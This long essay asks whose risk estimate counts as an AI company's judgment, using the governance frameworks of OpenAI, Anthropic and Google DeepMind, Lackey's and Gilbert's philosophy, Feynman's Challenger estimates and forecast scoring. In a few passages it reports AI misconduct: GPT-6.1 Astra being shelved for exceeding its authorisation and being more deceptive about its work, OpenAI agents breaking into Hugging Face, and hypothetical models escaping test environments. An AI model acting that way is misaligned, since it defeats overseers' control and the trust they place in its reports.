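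A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. It commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This comes fairly close to recording the case against a release, though people who favour the release could write it. The document also makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks in the European Union, so more than one board has authority over risk at OpenAI.

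These arrangements may not last. Constantin reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still used the framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, to classify its Astra model as having reached a "Critical" level of cyber capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also relays a Financial Times report, which OpenAI disputes, that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. Because that team supplies evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, disbanding it might leave the group with less information, though the group's place in the rules would not change.

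At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the officer, who make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and any deployment decision that follows from it. Anthropic therefore gives people at the top the last word on the risk estimate as well as the release. The procedure has no tie-break if the two disagree.

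After approving the report, the two must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. So for most decisions, the directors and trustees learn of objections afterwards.

There is an important exception when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by the argument that the model adds little to a danger other developers are creating anyway. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, because the argument is convenient for anyone who already wants to release. OpenAI also restricts this argument. Before it relaxes safeguards because a rival has released something dangerous, it must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival, but its conditions don't include board approval.

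Of the three companies, Anthropic comes closest to requiring that dissent be passed upwards. But its policy doesn't require anyone to count the objectors or say how senior they are, and the drafters may use the feedback to revise the report before sending it on. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on those reports. None of this requires Anthropic to publish its employees' disagreements. Outside reviewers' dissent has a clearer route to the public. Anthropic must engage such reviewers when a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. It must also ask them to state publicly where they disagree with its main claims.

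Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to trace. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that "approves model releases", and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors that makes recommendations about the long-term risks of more general AI. DeepMind has two further councils. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chairs one that evaluates research and advises the teams behind it, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Co-founder Shane Legg leads the other, which focuses on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

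Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out in some detail when the company will accept a model's risks, but those passages nearly always identify the assessor only as "we". A footnote leaves certain low-risk deployments to "the appropriate governance function". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section that DeepMind added in this version "thin". Google's description of the Launch Review forum doesn't identify its members or explain how they settle disagreements. The forum could still have the authority that Gilbert's theory requires, since a group's members can authorise a body that outsiders know nothing about, but an outsider who doubts one of the forum's decisions doesn't know whom to ask about it.

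### Can a company accept what it does not believe?

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks that theories like Gilbert's wrongly treat a group's official position as its belief. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), she describes a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. Because of the money at stake, they agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is not addictive and does not cause cancer, and they print this in its advertising. The company is obviously lying. But lying requires saying something you don't believe, and on Gilbert's theory the company believes whatever its directors have jointly accepted, so the theory implies that the company is sincere. Passing a resolution can't make a lie honest, so joint acceptance can't be enough for belief.

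The example resembles real events. In 1954 the leading American tobacco firms published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in hundreds of newspapers, saying, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about what they knew.

Lackey also discusses statements made with no concern for the truth. She imagines an oil company whose managers, after a spill, accept that the chemicals they are spraying on it are safe, without caring whether this is true. Such indifference may be the more realistic worry about AI companies. A manager with a launch date to meet could approve the sentence "we assess the risk as low" without believing or disbelieving it.

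Both examples depend on the difference between belief and acceptance. K. Brad Wray used this difference against Gilbert in *Collective Belief and Acceptance* (2001), arguing that groups adopt views to serve their goals and so accept those views rather than believe them. A board can decide to accept a claim because doing so would be useful, but nobody can decide to believe a claim for that reason.

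The gap between what a company decides and what it believes can be innocent. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a good precaution, but anyone who took it for OpenAI's belief would overestimate how alarmed the company was about those models.

Gilbert's defenders can reply that the tobacco directors never jointly accepted that smoking was harmless, but only agreed to say so. People who are committed to believing something as a body have to act, as far as they can, like a single believer, and a believer relies on her beliefs when she makes plans. If the directors set money aside for lawsuits from cancer patients, they are relying on the claim that smoking causes cancer, so the company believes that claim and is lying when it denies it.

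I find no fault with this reply as far as it goes, but it changes where an outsider should look.

On this view, the company's risk judgment is the claim the authorised people relied on when they decided, which they may never publish. At OpenAI it would appear in the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning and the written justification for accepting a risk, and at Anthropic in the unredacted risk report.

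Lackey can answer that determined directors will bring their plans into line with the lie as well. In 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory where Victor DeNoble had been studying nicotine addiction in rats. A company that stops collecting evidence and keeps the subject out of its memos may behave just as if its product were harmless, while every director knows better. Lackey therefore requires that a significant share of a group's operative members actually believe a claim before the group can believe it. (Her account of when such a belief is *justified* is a separate matter, and it gives more weight to the evidence members hold.)

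Her requirement weakens the authority view less than it first seems to. She still holds that the operative members determine the company's judgment, so an engineer's private doubts don't become Anthropic's doubts just because the engineer is right. But she denies that a signature proves belief, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to believe the judgment they approve.

Another reply is to talk about what the company accepts instead of what it believes. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described accepting a claim as adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do. Acceptance is enough for some outsiders. Once OpenAI has formally classified Astra as Critical, a regulator can insist on the safeguards that go with that classification, whatever Altman privately thinks of it. The classification is much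 less useful to someone who wants to know how likely a disaster is, because a company can accept a claim out of caution, convenience or fear of a lawsuit.

List and Pettit can reply that an organisation's judgment is whatever its procedure produces and its later decisions rely on, so a press release that contradicts that judgment is a lie. This answers the tobacco example, but it works only if the company uses the procedure. OpenAI's rules let the chief executive decide without the Safety Advisory Group. If that happened, OpenAI would have decided on a release, perhaps on one person's hunch, without forming a risk judgment through the procedure it set up for that purpose.

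## The view that the safety staff's judgment should count

Suppose a hospital tells a patient that he is healthy while its own radiologist has a scan showing a tumour. The radiologist's lack of authority to speak for the hospital would not excuse it, because the hospital had the scan and should have based what it told the patient on it.

The same reasoning favours counting the judgment of an AI company's safety staff. They run the tests, see the failures first and have most of the company's knowledge of its models' dangers. The authority view explains who can commit Anthropic or OpenAI to a judgment, but people can commit themselves to a claim without any evidence for it.

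In the strongest form of this view, the chief executive still makes the release decision and may decide that a 5% risk is worth taking. But she has no special insight into whether the risk *is* 5%, and she shouldn't replace the testers' estimate with a lower one because it makes her decision easier.

Outsiders have no good substitute for what the staff know. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that AI companies have often run new models internally without their usual safeguards, and that published tests may not reflect how the companies actually use them. Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he didn't point to a particular one. Employees can check such a claim far more easily than a regulator can.

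Some safety staff have little reason to exaggerate risks, though others may do so to protect their budgets. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) discussed Jan Leike, one of several researchers who had just left OpenAI. Leike had helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, and Salib argued that he could have moved to equally well-paid work on making models more capable, so he had little need to invent a danger to stay employed. The argument is weaker for junior testers, who have fewer job options.

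### Lackey on justified group belief

Jennifer Lackey's theory of justified group belief gives this case a philosophical basis. Her first condition is that a significant share of the group's operative members justifiably believe the claim, for reasons that are consistent when combined. Her second is that the claim would still have enough support if the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally. Evidence they should have had but failed to collect also counts.

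The reasons must be consistent. Two managers might both think a model is safe, one because it is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, and the other because, although it is strong enough, its safeguards would stop anyone who tried. Each may have decent grounds, but the company can't combine their reasons, because at least one of them is wrong about what the model can do.

The second condition gives the main reason to count the safety staff's judgment. On Lackey's account, cancer research counts against a tobacco company's belief that cigarettes are safe, whether or not the directors agree to consider it. Some philosophers hold instead that a group's reasons are whatever its members jointly accept as reasons. Lackey objects that the company could then justify its belief by agreeing to disregard the research. Similarly, suppose an AI company's executives read a reassuring summary while a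 tester has results showing that a safeguard fails one time in five. The company may not be justified in believing that the safeguard works, even if every executive was reasonable to believe the summary.

On Lackey's account, the tester's evidence can leave the company without justification for saying that the risk is low, even though the tester's estimate usually isn't the company's own because the tester usually isn't an operative member. A regulator could therefore tell Anthropic that it isn't entitled to a claim, without accusing it of secretly believing the opposite.

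In *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, the philosopher Jessica Brown questions the second condition, partly by asking what counts as a group's evidence. If one engineer in a company of several thousand people has an odd log file that nobody had any reason to open, it seems harsh to say that the whole company's belief is unjustified. A failed safety test is different because the company paid someone to produce the result, the tester had a duty to pass it on, and the managers had a duty to ask for it. Brown's doubts therefore weaken the case for counting stray knowledge much more than the case for counting safety staff's findings.

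### The Challenger estimates

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report about how likely people at NASA had thought such a disaster was.

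Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The two sides had reached their figures in different ways. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives so that ground control could destroy it if it fell towards a city. He looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out early design errors and allowing for unusually careful inspection brought the figure down to around 1 in 100.

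NASA officials objected that these rockets had been uncrewed. The shuttle carried a crew, they wrote, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be.

Managers also treated each safe return as evidence of safety. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the rings were never meant to erode at all. Feynman compared this reasoning to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from the first empty chamber.

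In a lecture the following year, Feynman (1987) described what happened just before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, and the temperature was 29°F. The engineers never changed their minds, but their manager did under pressure from NASA's Marshall centre.

Feynman then wanted to know whether engineers and managers also disagreed about the main engines. He asked three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, Mr Lovingood, wrote that he couldn't quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said his confidence was 100%, and then reduced it by 1 in 100,000.

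In the appendix, Feynman reports that engineers at Marshall put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. Both groups worked for NASA, so it is hard to say which figure was "NASA's estimate". On the authority view, it was the managers' figure, because they relied on it when they told Ullian that the shuttle was too safe to need explosives.

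Feynman couldn't tell whether the managers sincerely believed a figure that their own engineers thought absurd, or gave it to reassure the government and protect their funding. In his lecture he suggested a third possibility, which he called only a theory: senior managers had oversold the shuttle to Congress and preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, because not knowing let them be more "honest" when they asked for money. This would not be a defence on Lackey's account, because the evidence they avoided still counts.

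The shuttle's later record strongly favours the engineers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it retired the fleet in 2011. If the chance of loss was 1 in 100 each time, the probability of losing at least two was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the probability was less than one in a million. (NASA redesigned the boosters after 1986, so the flights weren't identical trials, but no plausible correction rescues the managers' figure.)

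The engineers' figures for the main engines are harder to judge. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. No shuttle was ever lost to a main-engine failure. If the chance of such a loss were 1 in 200 per flight, 135 flights would pass without one about half the time. If it were 1 in 10,000, they nearly always would. The record therefore slightly favours the Rocketdyne engineers' estimate, but it isn't enough to show which estimate was right.

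Feynman also collected the written answers after the accident, when engineers had good reason to be pessimistic, though Ullian had argued with the managers before it. He found no such split over the shuttle's onboard computers, where engineers and managers communicated well and kept to their standards, so having managers did not make the gap inevitable.

### How well safety staff judge

People who already fear AI are more likely to choose safety work. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that occurs when the people hired, or heard from, differ systematically from the rest. Some also choose their employer because of this fear. PBS News Hour reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

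Who chooses to join a safety team can raise its average risk estimate considerably, even if no one on the team has learned anything new about the risk. If 700 of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other 300 put it at 20%, the average is 7.4%. If 5% of the less worried group and 30% of the more worried group then go into safety work, the average among safety researchers will be about 15%.

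The most worried people may also refuse to join an AI company, or may leave it, which would make the remaining staff less worried on average. According to gcoleman86's *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in 2024, put the chance of catastrophe at 70% in July 2026. So an outsider can't just lower every safety team estimate by a fixed amount. A change in a researcher's estimate is more informative than the estimate itself. Someone who joined at 5% and moved to 20% after two years of tests has probably learned something, whereas someone who was at 20% all along may not have.

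Safety staff also see only part of the system. Feynman heard that when Challenger exploded, the people who worked on its main engines were all sure that the engines had caused it. They had good reason to worry about the engines, but they knew much less about the O-rings. Similarly, someone who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon may know little about how well her colleagues can detect an attempt to break into a computer network. Her estimate of the overall risk, like the chief executive's, will rest largely on what others tell her.

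Even direct experience can mislead people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In the trial, 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task.

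The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and outside machine-learning specialists, some from leading AI companies, had predicted 38%.

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In a new experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025, programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Still, the programmers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them, even though they had done the work themselves.

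Feedback may reduce such errors. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group. It tentatively suggests that they had the earlier results in mind, but says they may have overcorrected. METR also recommends that companies ask managers or productivity specialists about these gains rather than individual workers, whose answers may be more biased. This recommendation counts against the view that the person closest to the work always judges it best.

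These studies concern productivity, but Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is closer to catastrophic risk. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in those threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in prediction contests. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers.

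Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. On average, specialists had given a probability of 24.6% to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and superforecasters 9.7%. This is modest evidence for trusting people close to the technology about what it will soon be able to do. But participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

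The specialists' lead has since narrowed or disappeared. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median specialist expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Specialists also predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

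None of these comparisons covers safety staff at AI companies separately, and they may do better or worse than specialists in general. The evidence gives outsiders a reason to listen to safety staff about what a model can do, but much less reason to accept their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

### Executives are not always calmer

An executive's judgment has its own weaknesses. The founders' shares are worth billions, and bad news may sound less serious by the time it reaches executives. Feynman met a supervisor at the Kennedy Space Center who complained that his workers had ignored the manual. The supervisor hadn't talked to the workers directly. When Feynman did, he found that they had followed the manual exactly and that it was wrong.

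Some AI executives acknowledge the danger, although these weaknesses would lead one to expect them to play it down, as NASA's executives did. Dario Amodei told an audience in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that four months later he published an essay warning of civilisation-level damage. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called himself an optimist but conceded that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

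Sam Altman has been more guarded about numbers. CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026) reports that when Fortune asked him about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that companies and governments should act as though they could not tolerate the risk. His answer recommends how to act without giving his own estimate of the risk. The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026) attributes the 10% figure to two Anthropic researchers, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates from several better-known people.

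| Who | When | Estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | June 2025 | "Actually pretty high" | AI destroying humanity | Axios |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | September 2026 | None given | Human extinction | CNA |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Cited September 2026 | About 20% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
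| Two Anthropic researchers | September 2026 | 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade | The Indian Express |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly a researcher at Google | Cited September 2026 | 10–20% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly a researcher at OpenAI | July 2026 | 70% | Extinction or something close to it | gcoleman86 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist | Cited September 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined | Axios |

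Amodei's number is higher than his researchers', but that doesn't prove he is more worried than they are. His 25% is for things going really, really badly, which could happen without everyone dying, so he could put extinction at 5% and still give that number. The estimates also have different deadlines, which matters because a 10% risk per decade, if it stayed constant, would add up to more than 50% by the end of the century. All these figures concern AI in general, so none of them measures the risk from a particular company's next model.

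It is also unclear whether an executive's interests favor overstating or understating risk. When the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote publicly about the danger in September 2026, some people called it a blunder and others fear marketing before the company sold shares, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Salib doubts the marketing theory, because companies that sell dangerous products normally hide the danger. If he is right, an executive's alarm deserves some weight because voicing it goes against the executive's interests. But a warning about AI in general harms those interests much less than a warning about the model a company is about to sell.

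### Keeping a record of internal forecasts

A company could write down its people's predictions about risk and check them later to find out who judges risk well. METR recommends something similar for productivity. It would like to repeat its survey inside major AI companies and question the same people over time, to compare their forecasts with their later reports. No AI company appears to have published such a record for risk.

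Before each major test or release, safety staff, managers and directors would separately give probabilities for the same events, such as whether outside testers will break the safeguards within a month, whether the model will get out of its test environment, and whether the monitoring system will detect it. Each question needs a deadline, and somebody outside the teams should judge the answer. The company should also record what each person had read beforehand and, for new employees, what they thought on the day they joined. That would help separate what people learned inside the company from the views they brought with them.

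A standard way to grade such predictions is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If 10% of the events happen, a tester who always says 10% scores 0.090 on average, a manager who always says 2% scores about 0.096, and an alarmist who always says 30% scores 0.130.

The alarmist would stand out fairly soon, but the complacent manager would take much longer. About 225 independent predictions would be needed before the gap between her score and the tester's reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. To collect that many, a company that releases a few major models a year would have to ask for predictions about individual tests and safeguards.

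A successful warning can also make a good forecaster look bad. If NASA had postponed the launch on 28 January, Thiokol's engineers might have seemed overcautious for years. The questions should therefore be about what will happen if the company releases the model *as it is*. When the company fixes the problem first, the release doesn't show whether the forecast was right, so the record would leave out many of the cases in which the safety staff won the argument. The company could recover some of these cases by testing the unfixed model in a sealed environment.

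## The view that a company's conduct shows what it believes

Without scored forecasts, outsiders who distrust official statements tend to watch what a company does. If its leaders call a technology dangerous but keep building it at full speed, many people conclude that the leaders don't mean what they say.

There is a good case for judging what a company believes by its conduct. A company can issue a warning at little expense, and most of its employees' doubts never become public. Releasing a model, delaying it or fighting a law, however, costs money and happens largely in public. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that anything is a believer if treating it as one reliably predicts its behaviour, and Deborah Tollefsen applied a similar idea to groups in *Organizations as True Believers* (2002). On such a theory, an outsider should ascribe to OpenAI or Anthropic whatever risk estimate best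 explains its acts, no matter who signed the risk report.

### Reckless companies with careful employees

Conduct may also reveal something that a staff survey would miss. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovarik (2025) argued that an AI company could gamble with human extinction even if virtually every employee would rather it didn't. He reasons that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances, because it can't lose more than everything it has. He imagines a company that must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose 20% of its market share. If it cares only about money, it accepts the 10% chance, because a 10% chance of losing everything is a smaller expected loss than a certain loss of 20%.

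The employees would die with everyone else, so they would presumably choose differently. Kovarik describes several ways the company could take the gamble anyway, such as hiring selectively. Suppose applicants' estimates of the risk are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the true risk is 10%, and the company hires only people whose estimates are below 5%. Its staff will estimate the risk at 2.5% on average and sincerely think the gamble worthwhile.

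Dissenters may also be replaceable. If an employee refuses to help and the company finds someone who will, the refusal achieves little unless colleagues and future applicants refuse too. Kovarik points out that the company still loses time and probably a better worker, and he advises people not to comply with things they oppose. Or the company may divide up the relevant information. If recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that seldom talk each know one of them, nobody will recognise it. Kovarik expects most of this to happen without anyone planning it, because competition favours companies whose habits help their profits.

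Kovarik offers these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't claim to know how much each one matters. An OpenAI employee replied that most colleagues don't take extinction seriously anyway. But if Kovarik is even partly right, a company's past conduct may predict its next move better than its employees' opinions do.

However, nobody at the company may hold the belief that this conduct seems to show. If so, hiring habits and a lack of contact between teams would have produced the conduct without anyone weighing the evidence. A rival can still use the supposed belief to predict what the company will do, but it doesn't help anyone judge how dangerous the model is, because the company would have behaved the same way if the danger were much greater.

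### How many estimates fit one release

A company's decision to release a model is hard to interpret, even as a guide to what the company thinks. Suppose it gains 10 from the release and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If it compares expected gains and losses, it will release at any risk below 10%. If it counts the loss as 1,000, it will release only below 1%. An outsider can't tell from the release whether the company puts the risk at 8% and cares relatively little about the harm, or puts it at 0.5% and cares a great deal.

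Rivals make the range wider still. Let *r* be the chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. The company can then prevent only a share 1 − *r* of the expected harm by holding back. With *p* for the risk, *B* for the benefit and *H* for the harm, as before, it releases when

*p* < *B* / ((1 − *r*) × *H*)

| Loss from a catastrophe (*H*) | Chance a rival causes it anyway (*r*) | A company that gains 10 releases at any risk below |
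|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 5% |

If *r* rises above 0.9 in the first case, the company will release a model that it is certain will cause a catastrophe. Outsiders can't check what a company believes about *r*. A commenter on Kovarik's post suggested that employees often accept risky steps because they think their company's failure would hand power to less responsible companies. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many companies believe this about their own.

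The philosopher Frank Ramsey faced the same difficulty with individuals. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he proposed measuring a person's beliefs by the bets she would accept, but whether she accepts a bet also depends on how much she wants the prize. To separate the two, he would first find a claim that she doesn't care about and thinks as likely to be true as false, then use bets on it to measure how much she values various outcomes, and only then measure her other beliefs. This method requires a long series of choices, but AI companies make only a few big decisions a year, under changing conditions, and nobody can offer them the additional bets it would need.

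### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

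Shelving a model just before its launch is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is about as strong as evidence from conduct gets. The new model was better at complex tasks than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI already offered, and most customers would presumably have switched to it. If OpenAI gave up that improvement, it must have expected more harm from the new model than from GPT-6 Astra. But the decision doesn't show how much harm OpenAI expected from either.

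It is also unclear what kind of harm OpenAI was trying to avoid. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* noted that a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face over the summer. Another embarrassing incident could have badly hurt the company, so it could have had reason to cancel the model even if it thought the two models were equally unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

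Jain's explanation is more informative than the decision. The new model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company finds it hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted limits. Jain also said that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, so outsiders can infer little from the decision about what OpenAI would tolerate from a model that only its own staff use. They know all this because Jain told a reporter, so they are relying on an official statement to interpret the company's conduct, when they had hoped to judge the company without such statements.

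### Anthropic's pause pledge

Seven months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had seemed to move in the opposite direction. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its promise to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. One could easily conclude that Anthropic had become less worried.

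Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a different explanation. The previous policy had committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It still promised to follow stricter standards where it could be confident that its competitors were doing the same.

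In the formula's terms, Anthropic had changed how it treated *r*, possibly without changing its estimate of *p*. Suppose it put the risk at 20%, the loss at 100 and the gain from releasing at 10. If it ignores its rivals, it expects to lose 20 by releasing, so it holds back. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival would do the same harm anyway, it expects its release to add a loss of only 4, so it goes ahead.

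Anthropic also gave $20 million that month to a political group that campaigns for more AI regulation, according to Gold (2026), in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. The donation fits this explanation, because a company that thought the danger was small would have little reason to pay for rules on itself, while one that feels unable to slow down alone might well want rules that slow everyone. There are less flattering explanations. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The company was also reportedly considering a share sale, and a promise to stop work is awkward to explain to investors.

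The change is weak evidence in any case, because Anthropic had altered its plans but hadn't yet acted on them. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The old pledge had also been less binding than it looked. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. People who had treated the pledge as proof of how seriously Anthropic took the risk had read too much into it.

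Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself. If two companies each gain 10 from a release, count the loss as 100 and put *r* at 0.8 because of the other, both will release models that they think carry a 40% risk. If each were sure that the other would hold back, and neither had other competitors to worry about, both would hold back. Their decisions would therefore depend much more on what each expected the other to do than on how risky they thought the technology was.

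### Lobbying and the staff behind it

People also infer a company's beliefs from its lobbying. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most powerful models publish safety protocols and would have protected employees who reported dangers. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), argued that OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to most of the bill's requirements, so its opposition raised doubts about how firmly it meant to keep those commitments.

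The argument is good as a point about OpenAI's commitment, but it doesn't establish much about how serious OpenAI thinks the risk is. OpenAI (2024) told the bill's author that it supported the aim of developing AI safely but wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Someone who thinks the danger is severe could hold that position, as could someone who just wants to avoid penalties. Anthropic asked for changes to the same bill and then decided that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

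Some employees openly disagreed with their employers about SB 1047, California's AI bill, though fewer than people often suppose. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting it. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* records that the bill's sponsors were still citing "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" after the governor vetoed it. But many of the signatories had already left these companies, and others worked at Anthropic, which had come to favour the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a San Francisco Standard count in which only 37 of 113 signatories worked for companies that opposed it: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. OpenAI had employed about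 770 people the previous November, so its 15 were less than 2% of the staff.

OpenAI's researchers seem to have had much more influence by 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees claimed to have helped bring this about. Competition for the best researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep such people. Kovarik's argument about replaceable dissenters hardly applies to them, but it may still apply to their colleagues. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign that the company would tolerate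 only so much dissent.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives its policy positions. If so, its support for the two bills is evidence that its estimate of the risk has risen. That is plausible, given the attack on Hugging Face in July and the "Critical" cyber classification of GPT-6 Astra in September. But public hostility to AI had also grown, and Curi's sources said that executives now regarded some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Each of these explanations would account for the change and its approximate timing.

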